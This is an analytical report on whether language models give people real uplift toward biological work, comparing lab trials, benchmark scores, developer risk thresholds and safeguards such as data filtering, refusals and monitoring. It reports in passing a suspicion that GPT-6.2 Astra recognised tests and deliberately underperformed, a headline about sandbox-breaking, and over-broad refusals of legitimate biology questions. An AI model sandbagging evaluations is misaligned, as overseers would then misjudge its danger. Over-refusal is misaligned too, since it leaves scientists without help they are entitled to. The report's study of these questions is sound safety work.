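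Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. All participants first received four hours of training in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks.

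The core of the trial was a sequence of three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

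| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing at least this large an advantage for the group with models if the models made no difference. There was no sign of an advantage in the core sequence. There was some sign of one in cell culture, especially among people who attended nearly every session, and the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. No other task showed a significant difference.

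Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with access somewhat lowering the chance of success and with access more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is another reason to treat the estimate as rough. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher among those with models.

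The trial gives some support to both sides of the older dispute. Accurate pipetting was harder than expected. So few people could keep their errors within 5% that, on the second day, the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to the next tasks. This supports Olvera against her reader. But biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, and it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it.

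The other laboratory trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Some had a reasoning model and others had only the internet. Those with the model tended to do better, but with ten participants the difference could easily have been chance.

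### Why good test scores did not carry over

The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core sequence. Forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the result surprised many experts. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results rule out an enormous effect on the core sequence, but not a moderate one.

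The obvious explanation for the missing benefit is that the work requires bodily skill, and there is some evidence for this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, while a written answer can only describe them. This suggests text was the wrong medium for some of what participants needed, though they didn't necessarily need a mentor.

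The models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right method for joining them, which needs no manual skill.

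Of the 60 participants who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempts and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who had any chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials, which made it look as if about four in five had failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct.

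If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method, and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, a large share of the failures happened before manual skill mattered. Correct advice was not enough for everyone, since 17 people chose correctly and still failed.

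Novices also ask worse questions than test-writers. A VCT question contains the details that a virologist knew were relevant. The student's question would be easy for a model if she mentioned that her positive control worked, but a beginner might write only that her gel was empty, and might not know what a positive control is. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have shown what they failed to describe.

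Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, perhaps because people who were stuck asked more questions. As the weeks passed, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

How much better models would help depends on which of these explanations is right. Better models would fix wrong advice and might compensate for poor questions. They would do less about unsteady hands, unless they could watch the user work and comment. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and expect future trials to show more uplift. Their analysis can't show how much more, because nobody has tested the corrected advice in the laboratory.

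### Experienced users and newer models

Someone who already has hands-on laboratory skill should be able to use more of what a model offers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. It mentions experts in neighbouring fields, who could use a model to fill in what they lack. A plant biologist who can already pipette and run a gel has much less to learn than someone with no laboratory training.

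In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since reported larger effects. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available credit for written plans with a model and 37% with only the internet. Graders found flaws in even the best plans and judged none fully workable.

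These studies tested planning, and the developers ran them on their own models. No published trial appears to have compared how experienced scientists perform at the bench with and without a model, although written advice may help this group most.

No one appears to have published a bench trial of 2026 models either, with novices or anyone else. The Active Site trial mostly used models from o3's generation, and today's leading models clearly outscore o3 on the VCT. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help beginners, though it fairly measures how much mid-2025 models did.

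Newer written tests are meant to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because tests that use charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. For the 20 tasks in *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the data that a real laboratory had when it faced a decision, withheld the decision, and asked what experiment to do next.

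GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The grading has the same weakness as BenchBench-Protocol's, because it rewards matching what the laboratory did. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Yet Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist might include such a hint in a question without noticing, but a novice would rarely know what to hint at.

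## How the source changes the risk and the choice of safeguards

A person can follow a model's correct advice without knowing how the model produced it. That makes a good case for ignoring where the know-how comes from and measuring only how much models help.

### The case for ignoring the source

Suppose a student's PCR on leaf DNA fails. One model remembers that leaf extracts block the PCR enzyme, and another works out from her control that something in her sample is the problem. Both tell her to dilute her DNA, and the PCR works either way. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would likewise benefit equally whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out. Developers seem to accept this, because their official risk thresholds describe what a model helps people do rather than how it learned to help.

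It is also easier to measure how much a model helps people than to find out where its know-how came from. In an uplift trial, researchers can count how many people succeeded, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training text, and even insiders struggle to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or inferring it. A developer can filter the training data and test whether the model still gives dangerous advice, without needing to know why filtering works. Regulators have similarly approved some drugs on the strength of clinical trials before anyone understood how the drugs worked.

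This argument holds for anything people can test directly. But nobody can run a trial in which volunteers try to make a real weapon, so testers rely on harmless substitutes and written plans. Trials are also slow. The largest bench trial used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI alone has released several more capable ones since. Anyone choosing a safeguard therefore has to extrapolate to tasks and models that nobody has tested, and how well the existing results apply to those depends on how the model gets its answers. Doctors face the same problem when a patient differs from everyone in a drug trial, and knowing how the drug works helps them judge whether the trial's results apply.

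### Two models with the same score

A simple formula shows how much can depend on the source. Let e be the share of answers that a model has encoded, r the chance that it recalls an encoded answer, and i the chance that it infers an answer it has not encoded. Then

accuracy = e × r + (1 − e) × i

Here are two models with invented numbers.

| | e | r | i | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy where no answer is encoded |
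|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

On problems that nobody has written about, Model A would be right one time in ten and Model B more than half the time. A tester who looked only at the scores would miss this difference and treat the two models alike.

To tell such models apart, a tester needs questions whose answers can't be in the training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one attempt, a test called Bio-Probe for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results they had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis.

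A model that did well on Bio-Probe would probably be inferring the results, unless one of the academics had discussed them with a chatbot. But the test has only 21 results, and if each came with a single yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time. Predicting an experiment's outcome is also a different skill from fixing an experiment that has failed.

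### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about misuse. The entries in this table are inferences from how each explanation works, and nobody has tested most of them.

| | Pooling | Later training | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or novel threats | Mostly known ones, which people have written about | Whatever the added material covers | Both, if the model has the basic facts |
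| Who gains most | People with no experienced colleagues to ask | People whose problems resemble the training tasks | Skilled people who can describe a problem precisely and check the answer |
| Typical errors | Common misconceptions, and the usual answer to an unusual case | Weak answers on subjects the material left out | Sensible steps from a missing or invented fact |
| How far ability can be forecast | Fairly well, from how much people have written | Poorly by outsiders, since developers keep their purchases private | Poorly, since better reasoning could help with many subjects at once |
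| Safeguard that acts on the source | Data filtering, limits on hazardous publications | Control of commissioned data | None that would spare ordinary science |

Results from human teams give some support to the pooling explanation's account of who gains most. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that the best teams of experts score around 40% on the VCT, nearly twice the average individual score. If a model offers roughly what a good team does, it should be most useful to people who have no team. Moulange adds that a model could now help correct some of the publicly known mistakes made by groups that tried to make biological weapons.

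But a beginner also has to do the laboratory work. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and the existing skills of the people involved, and that turning a design into something physical is a "pinch point". *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, also predicts that trained people will benefit. It says AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but can't invent new viruses from scratch.

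The few suspicious cases a developer has made public involved trained people too. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases are weak evidence about who gains most, because a scientist's technical questions may be easier to notice than a beginner's vague ones.

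Progress in using AI to design viruses has been hard to forecast. Sundaram describes a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not yet modify or create pathogens, and that the data to train such tools were not known to exist. That September, according to Moulange, researchers announced that a specialised DNA model had designed working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses are far simpler than those that cause human pandemics, so the Academies were not exactly wrong. Still, AI-designed viruses arrived sooner than the missing data might have suggested.

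Recent scores don't clearly favour one explanation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, excluding refused questions, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on human pathogens, but worse on routine molecular biology and World Class Bio. If better reasoning were the main cause of progress, we might expect all four scores to rise. Changes in the training material would more easily explain the uneven pattern, although differences this small could have many causes.

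### Developers' risk thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

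OpenAI's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, make a similar distinction. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human intervention.

| Developer and model | Date | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
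|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Below Critical |

Anthropic was not very confident in either of its verdicts on novel weapons. In June it called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it still held its judgement "with some uncertainty". The company also revised its threshold for novel weapons between risk reports, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may not have judged older and newer models by the same standard.

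OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company decided in July 2025 to treat the agent as High in biology. OpenAI's rating in biology has not changed since. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's newest model, includes one set of biological tests for High and another for Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

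Such a rating would have consequences before release. OpenAI has already rated a model Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development at that level, whatever the release plans. They also call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

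If models get most of their know-how by pooling, they should reach the thresholds for known weapons well before those for novel ones, because there is no literature on how to make a weapon that nobody has made. The ratings so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit the other explanations, since inventing a weapon is harder than copying one.

The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It says the verdict depends mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical guidance. Models have a similar weakness in ordinary laboratory work, where they interpret results well but choose the next experiment badly.

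How soon that gap might close depends on its cause. If models lack judgement because scientists seldom write down how they choose between options, a developer could supply it quickly by paying experts to explain thousands of such choices. If judgement mostly requires better reasoning, it might improve as models get better at mathematics and coding, without anyone buying biological training data. A developer could delay the arrival of CB-2 in the first case by being careful about what data it buys, but in the second it would have to rely on other safeguards.

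The evidence behind these verdicts is also thin. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination*, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in Anthropic's human-run tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. On one automated task, the review estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it could do with a larger budget.

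Testers also disagree about GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and performed below its ability, though the tests may instead have measured different things. If thezvi is right, scores alone would understate the danger, and evidence about where the model got its know-how would become more valuable. A low score is more believable if the developer also left the relevant documents out of training.

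### How much filtering would achieve

The formula also shows why the effect of filtering is hard to predict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model recalls 70% of the answers it has encoded, and that a developer's filter cuts the share of answers encoded from 90% to 20%.

| Chance of inferring an answer that is not encoded (i) | Accuracy without filtering | Accuracy with filtering | Loss |
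|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The loss is the fall in e multiplied by (r − i), which here is 0.7 × (0.7 − i). Filtering therefore works best against a model that can only recall answers, and has no effect on one that infers them as reliably as it recalls them. Without filtering, the two models differ by only four points, so a developer looking at ordinary test scores would have little idea how much filtering would lower them.

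The formula assumes that a model never infers an answer it has encoded but failed to recall. If the model could do so with the same chance i, filtering would lower its accuracy at i = 0.5 from about 0.82 to 0.57. This drop is larger than the one the formula gives, but the model would still answer over half the questions correctly.

Filtering may also lower i, because a model needs background knowledge to make inferences. To conclude that something in a leaf extract is blocking the enzyme, it has to know that enzymes can be blocked. If the filter removed enough of this background to cut i from 0.5 to 0.2, accuracy would fall from 0.68 to 0.30 instead of to 0.54. But the same background is in ordinary textbooks, and a model without it would be less useful to every biologist.

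Even a modest loss of accuracy compounds over several steps. If errors are independent, a fall from 0.68 to 0.54 cuts the chance of five correct answers in a row from about 15% to 5%. This protects less if the person can tell when a step has failed and try again, as an experienced scientist often can.

Nobody knows the real values of e, r and i for laboratory know-how. The starting values of e and r are reasonable for encyclopaedic facts, because frontier models have encoded over 95% of the Wikipedia facts that researchers tested and recall roughly 70% of those without thinking. The value of i seems to have been near zero for the small filtered models that scored no better than chance on questions about specialised facts. It could be far higher for a frontier model diagnosing a failed experiment.

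### Safeguards that act on the source

Data filtering suits the pooling explanation best, but the harm it does to science is unusually hard to reverse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, and Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. If Anthropic had filtered the knowledge out of the training data, Mythos would lack it too. A vaccine researcher would then lose as much help as an attacker, unless the company paid to train a second, unfiltered model for approved users.

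Developers can control commissioned data by deciding what experts may write for training, which tasks the model may practise on and who checks the results. This would matter most if models gained their expert know-how mainly in later training. A developer could keep the most hazardous subjects out of contractors' instructions while still letting them write about extracting plant DNA, for example. Science would lose fairly little if the excluded subjects were narrow, but models would still miss some training useful for research on vaccines and treatments.

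OpenAI's latest biology model shows the limits of this approach. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI added no training data to make it. Yet it did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had extra training in the life sciences. On tasks from working scientists, for example, it scored 61.3% against 44.0%. So a general model can overtake a specialised one without extra biological training. Astra's ordinary training may have included plenty of purchased scientific material, though, so the comparison doesn't show that such material is unimportant.

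RL on harmless tasks could also make hazardous facts from pretraining easier for a model to recall, since RL on one set of facts can improve recall of others. A developer would have to test for this, because reading the training tasks would not reveal it.

Developers also need to monitor contractors' work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in which its bioweapon classifiers were not running on contractors' exchanges with its models. The gap is not evidence that the contractors wrote anything dangerous, but a company that relied on controlling commissioned data would need to check exchanges like these.

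Limits on hazardous publications would also target pooling, but at an earlier point. They can only affect new findings, since old papers are already widely available. They would also do little about common know-how, because withholding one more passage about a remedy changes almost nothing if a thousand others mention it. Withholding a paper would matter more for an unusual result, since that paper may be the only source. Even then, a model might infer the result from pieces that different groups had published separately, as Google's AI co-scientist apparently did with bacterial DNA.

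Limiting the details that scientists publish could seriously hinder research, because scientists need them to repeat and correct one another's work. Someone would also have to judge which details are hazardous before publication, when few people understand them. Limits are therefore easier to justify for a narrow class of new and dangerous results than for practical tips in general.

### Safeguards that act on the use

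Refusals happen when a user asks a question, so they can stop an answer whether the model would have recalled it or inferred it. They come from the model's own training or from classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. In its original account of the VCT results, SecureBio recommended that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep access.

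Comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-6 Astra gives an unusually clear measure of how much knowledge refusals hide, because the two models have the same parameters and therefore the same knowledge. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3% when OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. That is a difference of nine questions out of 60. Counting refusals as correct gives 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 90% for Astra, so this adjustment probably overstated what Astra knew.

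Refusals also block a lot of legitimate science. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version of Anthropic's November 2026 model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. Users had complained about earlier versions, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biological questions that Fable 5 diverted to a weaker model sometimes comically broad.

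Classifiers are also probably worse at recognising novel threats than known ones, because developers can't give them examples of something nobody has thought of. Refusals therefore work under all three explanations, but less reliably if a model can help design something new.

Usage monitoring looks at patterns across many conversations, which may reveal a purpose that no single question does. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to War on the Rocks, the users in Anthropic's five cases had hidden which countries they were in. Unlike refusing at the start, monitoring may not catch such people until they have received some help.

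Monitoring takes away some of researchers' privacy, and false alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose ten of a model's 10 million users are planning an attack, and monitoring flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and 100,000 innocent people. Human reviewers would have to find the ten, and many biologists would come under suspicion because their ordinary work resembles the activity that monitoring is meant to detect.

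Verified access lets developers loosen refusals for people they trust. To use GPT-Rosalind-6, an organisation has to show OpenAI a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over who uses the model. It must also have qualified people review the output before it informs experiments or publications. Verified access fits the reasoning explanation particularly well, because vetted scientists can still use the same reasoning that could help an attacker. The requirements are probably hardest to meet for small laboratories, independent researchers and newcomers, who have fewer ways to prove they are trustworthy.

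Vetted users still need to be monitored. If trained scientists gain more from a model than beginners do, the people most able to pass the checks are also those who could do the most with the model. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases might have looked like good candidates for access.

Physical checks apply later, when someone tries to obtain what the advice calls for. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of dangerous sequences, and are supposed to refuse suspicious orders. This check works the same way whether a model recalled its advice or inferred it, and even if the customer never used a model. For legitimate researchers, it mostly adds delay and paperwork, which should be small for most orders.

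However, these checks are incomplete. Gounder points to gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules on risky research. Moulange describes published work showing that some redesigned sequences can pass existing screening software. A list of known threats also offers less protection against a novel one, so physical checks are strongest where pooling would be most useful to an attacker. Sundaram notes that automation and standard methods could make laboratory work easier, which would make safety depend more on these checks.

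Refusals, monitoring, verified access and physical checks therefore all apply whichever explanation is right. Using several is better than relying on one, but it is easy to overestimate their combined protection. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts will together let through only 1% if they fail independently, but could let through as many as 10% if the same skilled people get past both.

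SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why overlapping safeguards are useful. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all the usual safeguards had refused them throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the early model failed to refuse.

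### Open-weight release and web search

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. After release, its developer can't monitor private copies, check who runs them or withdraw them, and users can remove the model's refusals by further training. Filtering the training data is much more attractive for these models, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for users to access once the refusals are gone. There is also no separate version for vetted users that filtering would make less useful.

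Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker might do with it. The company had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data. For the test, it trained a private copy to comply with dangerous requests and browse the web, then trained it further on expert data relevant to biological risk. After outside reviewers commented on the method, OpenAI added more material on fixing failed protocols. The resulting model did well on written biology questions but fell short of OpenAI's High capability threshold, partly because it did poorly on complex protocol troubleshooting.

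This is modest evidence that expert data and search can't easily make up for everything a model lacks. It doesn't show that the filter was responsible, because there was no unfiltered version for comparison, and a model of that size might have been weak at troubleshooting anyway. OpenAI also justified the release partly by pointing out that other open models were nearly as capable. The same argument applies to each new release, so it can't show how dangerous open models have become as a group. The best open models now do far better than the average expert on virology questions.

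Filtering an open model's training data also fails if the model learns the know-how from another model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is trying to prevent illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on Claude's outputs. A developer could remove every hazardous paper from its corpus, and its model could still learn some of what those papers contain through distillation. Controlling later training data therefore matters for open models even if the original model got its know-how through pooling.

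Web search weakens filtering whether the model is open or not. Suppose search supplies the right answer to a share s of the questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. The model's accuracy then rises from A to A + (1 − A) × s. If s were 0.5, search would raise the accuracy of the filtered model that scored 0.22 to 0.61, almost back to the 0.64 it had without filtering. For questions whose answers are hard to find online, s might be only 0.05, and accuracy would rise to 0.26.

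Filtering training data mainly protects details that experts mention only in passing, and only if the model can't infer them and a search engine can't find them. Limits on new publications keep findings out of search engines as well as future training data. A developer that runs the search tool can also block particular pages and monitor queries, but not when someone connects a downloaded model to the web.

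For downloaded models, physical checks are the main safeguard left that doesn't depend on the source of the know-how. Defences against outbreaks don't depend on it either. War on the Rocks argues that protection against biological risks from AI should be based on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, because AI tools mostly help people modify existing ones. The argument is weaker for a model that can reason its way to something new. But tests, treatments and protective equipment would also be useful in a natural pandemic, and funding them doesn't hinder legitimate science.
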